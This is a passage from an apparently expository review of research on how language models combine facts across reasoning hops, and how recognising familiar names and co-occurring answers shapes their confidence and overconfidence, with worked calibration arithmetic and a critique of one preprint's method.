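Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is selective. Their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published cases where it worked. The Dallas question is also easy. The model answered it correctly, and the bridge is a US state. The example shows that a large commercial model can look up a fact through an unwritten bridge, but it doesn't show how often that happens or what goes wrong when the bridge is a year.

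### Answers with no visible bridge

On some kinds of question, models seem to reach the answer without the bridge. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the bridge with a technique called the logit lens, which applies the network's final output step to a vector from a middle layer. This gives a ranking of the words the model would be most likely to output if that layer were the last. They concentrated on a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters, and on items where it got both hops and the combination right.

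The model took the compositional route when it had to translate a word's opposite into Spanish. The English opposite rose towards the top of the ranking in the middle layers, before the Spanish word did. When the task was to go from a film to its director's year of birth, the director's name never showed up, and the model reached the year by what the researchers call a direct route. Intermediate results appeared in one arithmetic task but not in another that differed only in the number the model had to add. Across individual items, 82% showed either a strong trace of an intermediate result or almost none.

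A direct route skips the bridge, but it doesn't require the model to have memorised a particular pair of names. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that models tend to go direct when adding a single fixed shift to the vector for the input word gives a vector close to the answer's. The fit of such a shift accounted for about 65% of the variation between tasks in how visible the intermediate results were. One guess is that a film title's vector carries some information about the film's era, which narrows down the director's birth year.

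The visibility of intermediate results only weakly predicted accuracy, accounting for about 22% of the variation across tasks in how often the model was right. Intermediate results were less visible when the model combined the facts incorrectly, but the researchers found little sign that this caused the errors. A model can evidently do well with or without using an intermediate result, so training it to use one more often might not make it more accurate.

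The logit lens can miss a bridge that the network stores in some other form. Khandelwal and Pavlick got similar results from a version of Patchscopes and from an experiment that altered the intermediate values, which makes a missed bridge less likely but doesn't rule it out. If direct routes are real, they may affect confidence, because when a model never represents the director, uncertainty about who the director was can't lower its confidence in the birth year. The experiments didn't test this inference, since they measured routes and accuracy but not confidence.

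Questions with more hops raise another problem for a strict layer-by-layer account. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used Patchscopes on questions of up to four hops that GPT-J and Llama 3 answered correctly. On two-hop questions, it found the order that Biran and colleagues describe. In Llama 3, the bridge first became readable around layer 5 at the end of the first name, and the answer around layer 10 at the end of the question. On four-hop questions the order reversed, and the final answer became readable around layer 4, before the first bridge at around layer 6.

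Liu and colleagues propose that the lower layers retrieve many possibly relevant facts at once, including some triggered by the question's wording alone, and that attention in the upper layers then selects among them. If so, a model that has learned every fact in the chain can still fail because the full question doesn't trigger enough of the later facts, or because the right answer doesn't stand out among those retrieved. When the researchers disturbed the early layers at the last few tokens, the right answer became less likely. In the weaker GPT-J, this had a larger effect than disturbing the first name, while in Llama 3 the effect was much smaller.

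An answer that becomes readable so early could also be a guess. If a question ends by asking for an official language, "English" is a reasonable guess before the model has identified any country, and some such guesses will be right. The researchers selected questions by whether the model answered the full question and every hop correctly, which doesn't rule out correct guesses. They also call their interpretation of the early signal a hypothesis, and they tested only small models.

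*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports gains from filler tokens, which suggests that running out of layers can't be the whole explanation. Filler gives a model more positions at which to compute, but every position has the same number of layers. If models failed only because they had too few layers for two lookups in a row, filler shouldn't help much. The gains make more sense if recall is unreliable and the extra positions give the model more chances to recall the facts.

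Models can even use a bridge that they fail to name when asked. Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, gave a model two documents per question, one identifying the bridge and one containing the answer, and kept only questions that needed both. When everything was in English, Gemma 3 named the wrong bridge but answered the second sub-question correctly in 7% of the cases where its overall answer was right. With Chinese questions and at least one document in another language, this rose to 33%. Removing text from the first document still made the right answer less likely, so the model was using that document. The facts came from documents, not memory, but the result suggests that a model's separate answers to the hops may not show how it answered the whole question.

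### What training has to supply

Experiments on already trained models can show where a combination fails, but they can't easily show why some combinations work and others don't, because the training text is too large and often secret. For *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) created their own training text. They invented 100,000 people, gave each one a birthday, a university, an employer and other details, and linked each person to a friend and an enemy. Then they trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on short biographies of these people, with five differently worded versions per person.

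The models learned the biographies almost perfectly. The smallest one scored 97% on single facts, but only about 1% when asked for the birthday of someone's friend. Versions up to six times as large did no better, and training on two-hop questions helped very little.

The researchers next tried nine kinds of extra training text. Some of it left out the friend's name when combining facts, as in "Anna's friend was born on 3 May", and some included it. Some was in ordinary sentences and some in RDF, a format that records facts as subject, relation and object. The combined facts were about only one group, the exposed people. The rest, the held-out people, appeared only in plain biographies. After further training on questions about three-quarters of the exposed people, the models answered questions about the remaining quarter and about the held-out people.

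| Extra training text | Two-hop, exposed people | Two-hop, held-out people | Single facts, held-out people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts in RDF | 1% | 1% | 97% |
| Combined facts in sentences, friend unnamed | 54% | 1% | 75% |
| Combined facts in sentences, friend named | 2% | 2% | 89% |
| Combined facts in RDF, friend unnamed | 71% | 1% | 40% |
| Combined facts in RDF, friend named | 2% | 2% | 37% |
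| Friend named and unnamed, RDF | 69% | 1% | 48% |
| Friend named and unnamed, sentences | 68% | 1% | 79% |
| Friend named and unnamed, sentences and RDF | 76% | 1% | 82% |
| All of these | 71% | 1% | 80% |

Text that left the friend unnamed helped a great deal, but text that always named the friend didn't help by itself. Karmim and colleagues suggest that only the unnamed form resembles the test, where the model has to work without the name.

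The model did not improve on two-hop questions about the held-out people. In several rows it had also become worse at single facts about them, so some of its two-hop failures are unsurprising. But the pattern held when the researchers repeated the experiment with a Llama-style network of similar size. After training on RDF text that left the friend unnamed, that network scored 99% on single facts about held-out people and 1% on two-hop questions.

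Even the scores for the exposed people may not reflect much combining. The extra text states combined facts outright, so a model could remember "Anna's friend" and "3 May" as a single fact. Three-hop accuracy stayed at 1% or 2% throughout, which also suggests that the models hadn't learned a general method. Karmim and colleagues similarly think that the extra text taught associations specific to particular people.

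### Why the second fact matters more

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, examined the two hops separately. They trained an eight-layer network on 40,000 invented facts written in symbols and 273,600 two-hop combinations of them. The combinations used 95% of the facts, here called practised facts. The network saw the other 5% only on their own.

With enough training, the model combined practised facts perfectly, even in pairs it had never seen. It also learned to answer many questions in which the first fact was unpractised, if the second was practised. When the second fact was unpractised, accuracy stayed near chance, however long the model trained.

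The failure occurred in the upper layers, after the network had identified the bridge entity. A representation of that entity had formed by layer 5, and the researchers could usually replace its vector with one for the same entity from an unrelated fact and still get the right answer. When the network learned a single fact such as "Lennon's spouse is Ono", its lower layers found the answer and its upper layers only passed it to the output. Learning single facts therefore never required the upper layers to start from an internal representation of Lennon and look up his spouse. A two-hop question does require this, and the upper layers can do it only for facts the network was trained on in combinations.

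To check this explanation, Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers on the unpractised facts again, this time presenting them as internal vectors instead of words. Accuracy on the failing questions rose substantially. They also built a looped network that sends its intermediate results through the same layers a second time, much as researchers do by hand in back-patching. It got 97% of questions right when only the second fact was unpractised, and 84% when both were. A version trained on natural-language facts from Wikidata got 79% and 66%, respectively.

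Zhang and colleagues' results support half of the late-bridge hypothesis, that upper layers may be unable to use a bridge to look up a fact that the model knows. In their network, this happened without any unusual delay. The network, with eight layers and a few thousand symbols, is much simpler than a commercial model, but earlier experiments on much larger models fit the same pattern.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* trained models on invented facts about marriages and birthplaces, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The training data included 30 paraphrases of each question and answer, and many worked two-hop examples about other characters. The models still did no better than chance at combining two invented facts unless they wrote a chain of thought.

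The researchers then tested whether Llama 3 was storing the facts in the wrong order. They trained only the lower layers on the first hops and only higher layers on the second hops, so that each first fact would be stored below the second fact that depended on it. Accuracy remained at chance. They also point out that if order were the only obstacle, about half of all combinations should have worked by luck even without this training. The training worsened recall of the single facts, which makes the test less conclusive, but the result still counts against the simplest version of the late-bridge hypothesis. It is expected under Zhang and colleagues' explanation, because the upper layers still learned each second fact from written names and never from an internal bridge.

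The result was different when the second fact was real. The researchers trained Llama 3 on the fact that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, for example, and relied on its original training for who created Scala. Across 17 sets of such facts, it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without writing any steps. It had learned only about 65% of the real second facts, so even perfect combining would not have raised its score much above 65%. The researchers found this success surprising and did not explain it. It closely resembles the case in which Zhang and colleagues' network succeeded, because the first fact was new and the second had probably appeared in combinations during Llama 3's original training.

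Models could also combine two invented facts when both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. When the facts share a document, the model can learn to associate Russ with Showing directly, so it may be using a direct route there too.

### From invented people to famous ones

Famous people appear in text in more ways than Karmim and colleagues' held-out people did. Text about John Lennon mentions him as the answer to some questions and the starting point for others, often without naming him, as in "the singer's widow". In the *Lessons* experiments, each invented spouse appeared in only two single facts and one combination. Karmim and colleagues acknowledge that related facts in ordinary long documents might have the same effect as their special training text, but their experiment can't determine whether they do.

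Newer models suggest that ordinary text supplies much of what a model needs to combine facts. Gemini 3 Pro succeeds on arbitrary chains, such as finding the element whose atomic number equals Tesla's age at death, which shows that it can combine at least some real facts without having seen them together. This doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues, because ordinary text may often require a model to identify an element from an atomic number that the text doesn't state. But near-zero scores on questions about invented people are a poor estimate of how often a large model fails on questions about real people.

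The importance of the second fact probably carries over better than the scores do. It could help explain why models in the tests by Yang and colleagues did much better when the bridge was a country than when it was a year. Writers often refer to a country without naming it, as in "the capital of her native country", and then add a fact about it, but they have less reason to do this with years. Nobody has tested this explanation, or Yang and colleagues' own, on the training data of a large commercial model.

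If this is right, Marie Curie's fame helps with only the first step of the question about her. A model has read her year of birth many times and should recall 1867 easily. Its ability to then get from 1867 to Andrew Johnson without writing the year down depends on how it learned about presidents, and we can't infer that from her name in the question.

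## How familiar names make a model judge that it knows

Marie Curie's fame may not help a model recall that Andrew Johnson was US president in 1867, the year she was born, but it could still make the model more confident that it can answer. Researchers have found a four-step mechanism in several models that would have this effect if it also operates on composed questions.

1. The model recognises the names in the question. Researchers have found internal signals that separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones.
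2. Recognition prevents a refusal. This step has causal evidence, because refusals changed when researchers altered the signals, but the tests used questions about a single name.
3. The model attempts an answer, although nothing has checked whether it can combine the facts. For composed questions, this step is an inference.
4. The model is more confident in the answer than it should be. The evidence comes from single facts, much of it is correlational, and it points to more than one cause.

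### Signals for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied the first two steps in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if the model got them all wrong, and dropped the rest.

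They then looked for the difference inside the network using sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite each internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Many of these directions correspond to something a person can recognise. The researchers measured how often each direction was active at the last token of known names and of unknown names, and scored it by the difference. A direction active on 90% of known names and 10% of unknown ones would score 0.8. They ranked the directions by their lowest score across the four kinds of entity and chose the top ones, which excluded directions that only picked out famous athletes.

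The best directions were in the middle layers, and a small change to a name could switch which one was active. The known-entity direction was active on "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men", while the unknown-entity direction was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

The researchers tested whether these signals affect behaviour by adding the directions to the network's vectors as it answered, a technique called steering. They used the chat version of each model, which Google had trained to decline some questions it couldn't answer, and asked 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown-entity direction made the 2-billion-parameter model refuse almost every time. When they altered the weights so that no layer could add anything along that direction, refusals fell sharply.

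Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a non-existent basketball player the model had previously declined to discuss. The evidence that an unfamiliar name triggers refusal is therefore stronger than the evidence that a familiar name suppresses it. The difference matters little for the Curie question, which contains no unfamiliar name to trigger a refusal.

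The steering was also very strong, since the added vector was about twice as long as the existing one. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1.

Ferrando and colleagues also found that the unknown-entity direction weakened the attention that normally carries facts about a name to the end of the question, so it interfered with recall as well as encouraging refusal. They found separate directions that seem to represent uncertainty and that predict wrong answers. A network may therefore contain signs that an answer may be wrong even when it recognises the name.

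### Refusal as the default

Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin, also describe a circuit that affects whether the model answers a question or declines. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks a question, and "known" features, which respond to known names and answers, inhibit this group. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, his name activates the "known" features, the "can't answer" features weaken, and the model answers "basketball". When a user asks about Michael Batkin, an invented person, the "can't answer" features stay active and the model declines. The researchers could make the model invent an answer about Batkin by artificially activating the "known" features.

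Here, recognizing a name suppresses refusal, whereas in Gemma most of the effect came from the signal for unknown names. The two companies may have trained their models to decline in different ways, or the methods may have detected different parts of a similar mechanism.

One of the traced examples shows how the circuit can fail. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper that he did not write. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that his familiar name suppressed the refusal even though the model could not recall one of his papers. This is a single example, but it illustrates the difference between recognising a name and knowing the fact that the user wants.

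### What must hold for composed questions

Both studies concern questions that name one entity and ask for a fact about it. Their results apply to the Curie question only if "Marie Curie" has the same effect on refusal when the answer is not a fact about her, and if no later signal restores the refusal when the model has trouble getting from 1867 to a president. The uncertainty directions in Gemma make the second condition doubtful.

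A third assumption is that a model that stops refusing to answer is confident in its answers. Such a model may still state a confidence of only 0.4, so steering experiments that count refusals can't show by themselves that familiarity causes overconfidence.

Recognition may mislead a model more on composed questions, because the signal appears at the names in the text and a sequential question does not name the bridge. "Where was Marie Curie's grandmother born?" names only Curie, who is very famous, but the model needs the birthplace of her grandmother, who is obscure. If the model relies on recognising names, this question will seem as familiar as one about Curie's own birthplace.

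Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models can follow a strong association even when they know the fact that should overrule it. They wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, added a fact that ruled out one of them, and asked models which scientist matched. In the version that depended most on recall, eight set-ups using GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models had error rates from 2.5% to 37% across 2,925 questions. Models made many of these errors even when they could answer the relevant factual questions separately.

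Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to associations that are more common in training text than the decisive fact and outweigh it. In their mathematical account, they make the strong simplifying assumption that the prompt does not change which of the two candidates seems more plausible. The questions also force a choice between two names, so they do not test whether familiarity keeps a model from declining to answer.

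### Familiar parts and the human feeling of knowing

Psychologists tested the effect of familiar parts on people long before language models existed. Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, ran two experiments with arithmetic problems such as 23 × 27. Most people don't know the answers to such problems by heart, but can learn them by seeing the same problem repeatedly.

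Before answering each problem, participants had less than 850 milliseconds to decide whether they could retrieve the answer from memory or would have to calculate it. They didn't have time to work out the answer, so their choice reflected a quick feeling of knowing. At first, this feeling seemed to increase with actual knowledge of the answer. The feeling and the knowledge had been hard to tell apart because people who often see a whole problem also often see its parts.

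The researchers therefore varied how often people saw complete problems separately from how often they saw the parts. People's feeling of knowing tracked how often they had seen the parts more closely than it tracked whether they knew the answer. They could feel that they knew an answer because the numbers were familiar, even if they had never learned the answer to that combination.

This is a close human parallel to a composed question with famous names. But the participants made a snap judgment and could then fall back on calculation. A language model that answers immediately has no such second stage, although one that writes a chain of thought does.

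In *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, Schwartz and Metcalfe had participants learn pairs of words, with the first word serving as a cue for the second. Before the test, participants rated half of the cue words for pleasantness, which made those words more familiar. In two experiments, the ratings raised participants' feeling of knowing but did not improve recall. Having participants generate the second word instead of reading it improved recall but did not affect the feeling of knowing.

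A rival explanation for such feelings is that people judge by how much information comes to mind, whether or not it is correct. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, propose that familiarity and the amount of information both matter, but at different times. Familiarity acts early, and if it is high enough, people search their memory further and what they find influences the judgment. On this account, a famous name could prompt a person to search their memory, and a vivid but wrong answer could then make them more confident.

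### Related information and the model's judgment

Language models often judge that they know single facts when they do not. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* that Qwen2.5-7B judged it could answer 68% of the trivia questions it later got wrong. They then trained an extra component to make this judgment more accurate. The judgment is again a score from 0 to 1, based on the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

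They tested this trained model on 1,460 trivia questions with short pieces of text placed before them, excluding any text that contained the right answer. The table gives the average judgment and accuracy, and the difference between them.

| Text before the question | Judgment of knowing | Accuracy | Judgment minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.599 | 0.408 | +0.191 |
| Unrelated words | 0.184 | 0.424 | −0.240 |
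| Related words | 0.674 | 0.478 | +0.196 |
| Unrelated sentences | 0.298 | 0.436 | −0.138 |
| Correct related sentences | 0.677 | 0.510 | +0.167 |
| Incorrect related sentences | 0.772 | 0.397 | +0.375 |

Replacing unrelated words with related ones raised the model's judgment that it knew the answer from 0.184 to 0.674. The effect of familiarity was much smaller than this, because about 85% of the difference came from unrelated words lowering the judgment below its level for the bare question. Related words raised the judgment by only 0.075 and raised accuracy by almost as much, so the model was no more overconfident with them than without them.

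The incorrect sentences are better evidence of a harmful effect. They raised the judgment by 0.173 while accuracy fell slightly, which almost doubled the overconfidence. The experiment varied the information available alongside the question but not the familiarity of the names in it, which stayed the same in every condition. The results therefore fit the account of human judgment based on what comes to mind at least as well as the one based on familiar terms.

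A second experiment by Fu and colleagues also supports that reading. They sampled 16 answers to each of 5,000 questions and kept the 1,149 questions on which every sample was wrong. The average judgment was 0.41 when the samples varied most, and 0.81 when the model gave nearly the same wrong answer each time. Only 31 questions fell in the most consistent group, and the overall correlation was weak, at 0.24. Still, if a shortcut repeatedly leads a model to the wrong president, the shortcut might also make the model especially sure that it knows.

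The model also judged its own knowledge more accurately after working on a problem. On 440 mathematics problems, when it saw only the question, its average judgment differed by just 0.05 between the problems it solved correctly and those it got wrong. After it wrote out its full reasoning, the difference was 0.32. Mathematics isn't factual recall, but in both cases a short question can require an unstated step that the model will get wrong.

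These results describe a specially trained version of one model. Fu and colleagues did not run the same tests on a matched version without the training, so they can't determine whether the training created this sensitivity to context or preserved a sensitivity the model already had.

There is also evidence that models can judge their knowledge by more than familiar names. Park and colleagues taught a small Qwen2.5 model facts about fictional events, which it could not have read about before, and then used ordinary trivia questions to train it to judge its own knowledge. Its sensitivity on the fictional questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65, on a scale where 0 means that its judgments are unrelated to its accuracy and 1 is moderate. The training did not include judging the fictional facts, so the improvement carried over to new material.

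The fictional setting rules out familiarity from earlier reading, but the model learned only half of the question-and-answer pairs during the experiment, and the wording of those questions may have become more familiar along with the answers. Even so, the result suggests that a model's judgment does not always have to depend on how famous a name is.

### Fame compared with knowledge of the fact

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compared how well a name's fame and a model's knowledge of the fact predict the model's stated confidence. The study used 200 questions about entities with either very many or very few Wikipedia page views. Models read a document giving a wrong answer, reasoned about it, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

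The table shows how strongly confidence correlated with the entity's page views and with whether the model knew the fact before reading the document.

| Model | Correlation with fame | Correlation with knowing the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.384 | 0.387 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning on | 0.389 | 0.396 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.291 | 0.283 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.316 | 0.245 |
| GPT-4o | 0.312 | 0.211 |
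| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.234 | 0.132 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning on | 0.196 | 0.104 |

Fame predicted confidence better than knowledge did for GPT-4o, Llama and Gemini, and about as well as knowledge did for Claude and DeepSeek. These differences suggest that training on text does not inevitably make a model rely on fame.

Models also seem to sort entities by fame into two rough groups. They tended to state a confidence of 5 for famous entities and 3 for obscure ones. Among the obscure entities alone, confidence did not correlate with page views, but it correlated weakly (0.13) with whether the model knew the fact.

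The questions in this comparison covered only very famous and very obscure names, which can make fame look more important than it would be across a normal range. The models also saw a contradictory document, so their ratings may partly reflect how convincing it was. Since models know more facts about famous entities, simple correlations can't fully separate the effect of fame from the effect of knowing more facts. The study is a single-author preprint, and a few of its references give the author only as "Others".

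### Wrong answers that often appear with the question

The studies above mostly consider how familiar the name in the question is. Ni and colleagues also considered the answer, and how often it appears in the same Wikipedia documents as the question's entity. They asked six models who directed a film or performed a song, and asked three of them where a basketball player was born. They measured confidence as the average probability of the answer's tokens.

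They first compared ChatGPT's (GPT-3.5) wrong answers with the right ones. Depending on the dataset, about 40% to 70% of the wrong answers were more popular than the right answer, and 20% to 40% appeared more often with the question's entity. For instance, a model might name a film's producer instead of its director. The preference for popular answers was strongest for basketball. For films, wrong answers were typically less popular than right ones, with Wikipedia pages in a median of 5 languages compared with 21.

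The researchers then asked what predicted confidence in the wrong answers. They used partial correlations, which measure how closely two quantities are related after accounting for the others. These are the results for the three models that answered all three kinds of question.

| Questions | Model | Question and answer appear together | Fame of question's entity | Fame of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
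| Films | Llama 3 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Films | Qwen2 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| Films | ChatGPT | 0.50 | 0.06 | −0.11 |
| Songs | Llama 3 | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Songs | Qwen2 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Songs | ChatGPT | 0.66 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Basketball | Llama 3 | −0.10 | 0.16 | −0.02 |
| Basketball | Qwen2 | −0.02 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Basketball | ChatGPT | 0.04 | 0.16 | −0.10 |

In all six models, how often the question's entity and the answer appeared together predicted confidence on film and song questions better than the entity's fame did. For wrong answers about film directors, the fame of the answer was an even better predictor in several models. On the basketball questions, the association between player and city barely predicted confidence, and the player's fame was the best predictor, though a weak one.

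The film and song results suggest that a model's confidence depends more on the pairing of subject and answer than on the subject's fame. This is a problem for the simplest version of the familiarity account, in which Marie Curie's fame would make a model equally sure of any president it named in answer to a question about her. Warren Harding presented Curie with a gram of radium at the White House in 1921, so his name appears with hers in accounts of her life. For that reason, a model that fails to find the president of 1867 might be more confident answering Harding than Lincoln, although Ni and colleagues did not test composed questions.

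The fame of the names in a question could still influence a model's judgment before it has an answer to consider. Ni and colleagues measured confidence in finished answers, so their results don't rule out an early effect of familiar names followed by a stronger effect of associated answers. Koriat and Levy-Sadot propose a similar sequence for people.

The basketball results may also be relevant to composed questions. Players and their birthplaces rarely appear together in Wikipedia, with a median of one document for the wrong answers and three for the right ones. Ni and colleagues think this is why the association had so little effect. Curie and the president in 1867 probably rarely appear together either, so fame might matter more for that kind of question than it does for films. But correlations of about 0.16 are weak evidence for this, and they do not show that fame causes the confidence.

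Ni and colleagues also used popularity to correct confidence. They trained a small network that takes the model's original confidence and the popularity measures and predicts whether an answer is right. With all the measures included, average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254, and expected calibration error fell from 0.356 to 0.050.

Most of that improvement in calibration did not depend on popularity. A network of the same design that received only the original confidence reduced the error to 0.052. Adding how often the question and answer appeared together mainly helped separate right answers from wrong ones, raising AUROC from 0.840 to 0.877. This helped because right answers usually had stronger associations with the question than wrong answers. For films, ChatGPT's right answers appeared with the film in a median of nine documents, compared with two for its wrong answers.

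On a composed question, the same correction could make a right answer look doubtful. "Andrew Johnson" is correct even though few documents mention him with Marie Curie, and a correction learned from films and songs would probably lower the model's confidence in that answer. A fairer test would check each hop separately, first Curie with 1867 and then 1867 with Johnson.

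## How much confidence a composed answer deserves and how much it gets

Suppose a model has a 0.95 chance of being right about the year Marie Curie was born and a 0.90 chance of being right about who was president that year. If the two are independent, it gets both right with probability 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. Any dependence between them makes little difference. The model gets at least one fact wrong 15% of the time (5% + 10%) if the errors never coincide and 10% of the time if they overlap as much as possible, so the probability of getting both right is between 0.85 and 0.90.

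The model still has to combine the facts. If it does so correctly 60% of the time when it has both, a compositionality gap of 40%, its confidence in the answer should be 0.855 × 0.6 = 0.513, ignoring lucky guesses. The table shows how overconfident the model would be under four ways of choosing its confidence.

| Confidence the model gives | Value | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Its confidence in the stronger fact | 0.95 | 0.437 |
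| Its confidence in the weaker fact | 0.90 | 0.387 |
| The chance that both facts are right | 0.855 | 0.342 |
| The chance that both are right and it combines them | 0.513 | 0 |

A model that reports 0.90 confidence when it should report 0.513 is overconfident by 0.387. Only 0.045 of this comes from ignoring that both facts have to be right. The other 0.342 comes from ignoring that the model may combine them incorrectly.

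The confidence an answer deserves therefore depends heavily on how the model produces it. At GPT-4o's success rates on the SOCRATES questions, an answer with the same two hop probabilities would deserve about 0.06 without written reasoning (0.855 × 0.076) and 0.79 with it (0.855 × 0.928). A model that reported 0.90 in both cases would be slightly overconfident with written reasoning and far too confident without it.

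An average success rate can also hide large differences between types of questions. If GPT-4o's confidence in every immediate answer matched its average success rate, it would be calibrated overall, but its confidence would be far too low on questions that link facts by a country and slightly too high on those that link them by a year.

### Lucky hits and shortcuts

A model can also be right when it lacks one of the facts. The full probability of a right answer is:

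P(right) = b × c + (1 − b) × g

Here b is the probability that the model has both facts, c is how often it answers correctly when it has both, and g is how often it answers correctly when it lacks at least one. In the example, b is 0.855 and c is 0.6. If g is 0.1, lucky guesses add 0.145 × 0.1 = 0.0145, and the answer deserves a confidence of about 0.53. On a yes/no question, where g is about 0.5, lucky guesses add about 0.07.

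If c comes from a measured compositionality gap, it already includes guesses and shortcuts that worked when the model knew both facts. Adding a separate allowance for them would count them twice. Filtering out the shortcuts, as Yang and colleagues did, gives a figure lower than calibrated confidence should be.

A reliable shortcut can justify more confidence than either fact does. If a model has memorised a direct link from a name to an answer and that link is right 97% of the time, the answer deserves a confidence of 0.97, even if the model is unsure of the year that connects the two. A confidence of 0.90 in a composed answer is therefore not a mistake in itself.

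### Does one confirmed fact make a model surer of a wrong answer?

In the preprint *Anchored Confabulation*, Lathkar (April 2026) claims that giving a model one correct intermediate fact makes it give confident wrong answers more often, and that giving it all the facts removes the effect. Lathkar's explanation is that the confirmed fact acts as an anchor, and the model then fills in the rest of the chain from memory in fluent, specific language. If this is right, a familiar first hop might have a similar effect on a model that answers from memory alone.

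The main experiment worked as follows.

1. Lathkar took 160 three-hop questions from MuSiQue, a collection of questions with two to four hops that includes the right answer to each hop.
2. A search system found five passages for each question, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered with those passages in its prompt.
3. Lathkar repeated this with the right answer to the first hop added to the prompt, then with the answers to the first two hops, and then with all three.
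4. A program gave each reply a confidence score based on its wording. Hedging phrases lowered the score, and names and other specific details raised it.
5. Lathkar compared the scores of two groups of questions. One group contained the 99 questions that a different system, which searched a graph of linked facts, had answered better than Sonnet did without any supplied facts. The other contained the remaining 61.

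The measure is how often a random question from the group of 99 has a higher confidence score than a random question from the group of 61. It works like AUROC, so 0.5 means confidence has no relation to the grouping. Lathkar takes a value above 0.5 as a sign that the model is more confident when it is wrong. The table gives this measure for the main experiment and for several variations on the same 160 questions.

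| Model and set-up | No facts | One fact | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.613 | 0.656 | 0.595 | 0.536 |
| Sonnet, second wording-based score | 0.616 | 0.589 | 0.492 | 0.551 |
| Sonnet, no retrieved passages | 0.594 | 0.534 | 0.522 | 0.541 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.570 | 0.526 | 0.626 | 0.533 |
| Haiku, second wording-based score | 0.614 | 0.662 | 0.565 | 0.461 |
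| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.616 | 0.591 | 0.598 | 0.583 |
| GPT-4o, rating its own confidence | 0.730 | 0.684 | 0.703 | 0.577 |

The claim rests on the rise from 0.613 to 0.656 in the top row, but neither number is a rate of confident wrong answers. Lathkar assigned questions to the two groups before supplying any facts and never reassigned them, so a question stayed in the group of 99 even if the extra fact led Sonnet to the right answer. The measure can therefore rise because the model has become more confident in correct answers.

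Suppose a model gets two questions wrong, with confidence scores of 0.5 and 0.7, and two right, with a score of 0.6 on each. The measure is 0.5. The model is then given one fact that lets it correct both mistakes, and its scores on those questions rise to 0.9. The measure rises to 1.0, although the model no longer gives any wrong answers.

The grouping is also only a rough indicator of which answers were wrong. It is based on whether the graph system did better, so a question that both systems failed equally badly is in the same group as one that both answered well.

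Chance could also easily explain the rise. With groups of 99 and 61, the sampling error of each value is about 0.045 by a standard formula, roughly the size of the rise. Lathkar's significance tests compare each of these values with 0.5, not with the value for a different number of facts. Another run on the same questions, also with Sonnet and no supplied facts, gave 0.702, so results can differ between runs by more than the rise.

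The variations don't make the case stronger. One fact raised the measure in only two of the seven rows. For Sonnet, the rise disappeared when Lathkar scored the same replies with the second wording-based measure, and it became a fall when Sonnet had no passages to read, which is the condition closest to a model answering from memory. The measure also fell in the GPT-4o row, the only one that uses stated confidence.

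Lathkar proposes a law to explain where the effect appears. The number of facts needed to trigger it is the number of hops divided by three, rounded down, which gives zero for two hops, one for three or four, and two for six. The two-hop result was flat, as the law predicts. For four hops the law predicts a weaker rise, but the measure fell from 0.672 to 0.649, and Lathkar still counts this as a confirmation in the main text. The six-hop prediction has not been tested.

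The drop to 0.536 with three facts is more consistent across models. It happens because the answer to the last hop is also the answer to the whole question, so the third fact gives it away. The drop therefore doesn't prove, contrary to Lathkar's argument, that missing facts caused the earlier confident errors.

### Confident wrong answers by number of hops

Lathkar also reports a rate of confident wrong answers, but only for questions with no supplied facts. This rate is the share of Sonnet's wrong answers that scored above 0.6 for confidence, based on their wording.

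| Hops | Questions | Wrong answers that sounded confident |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 264 | 33% |
| Three | 160 | 48% |
| Four | 76 | 30% |

The rate peaks at three hops and then falls, so it doesn't support a simple rule that longer chains produce more confident errors. It also leaves out the right answers, so it doesn't measure overconfidence. If Sonnet sounded confident in 48% of its right answers too, its tone wouldn't help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones, but that alone would not make it overconfident on average.

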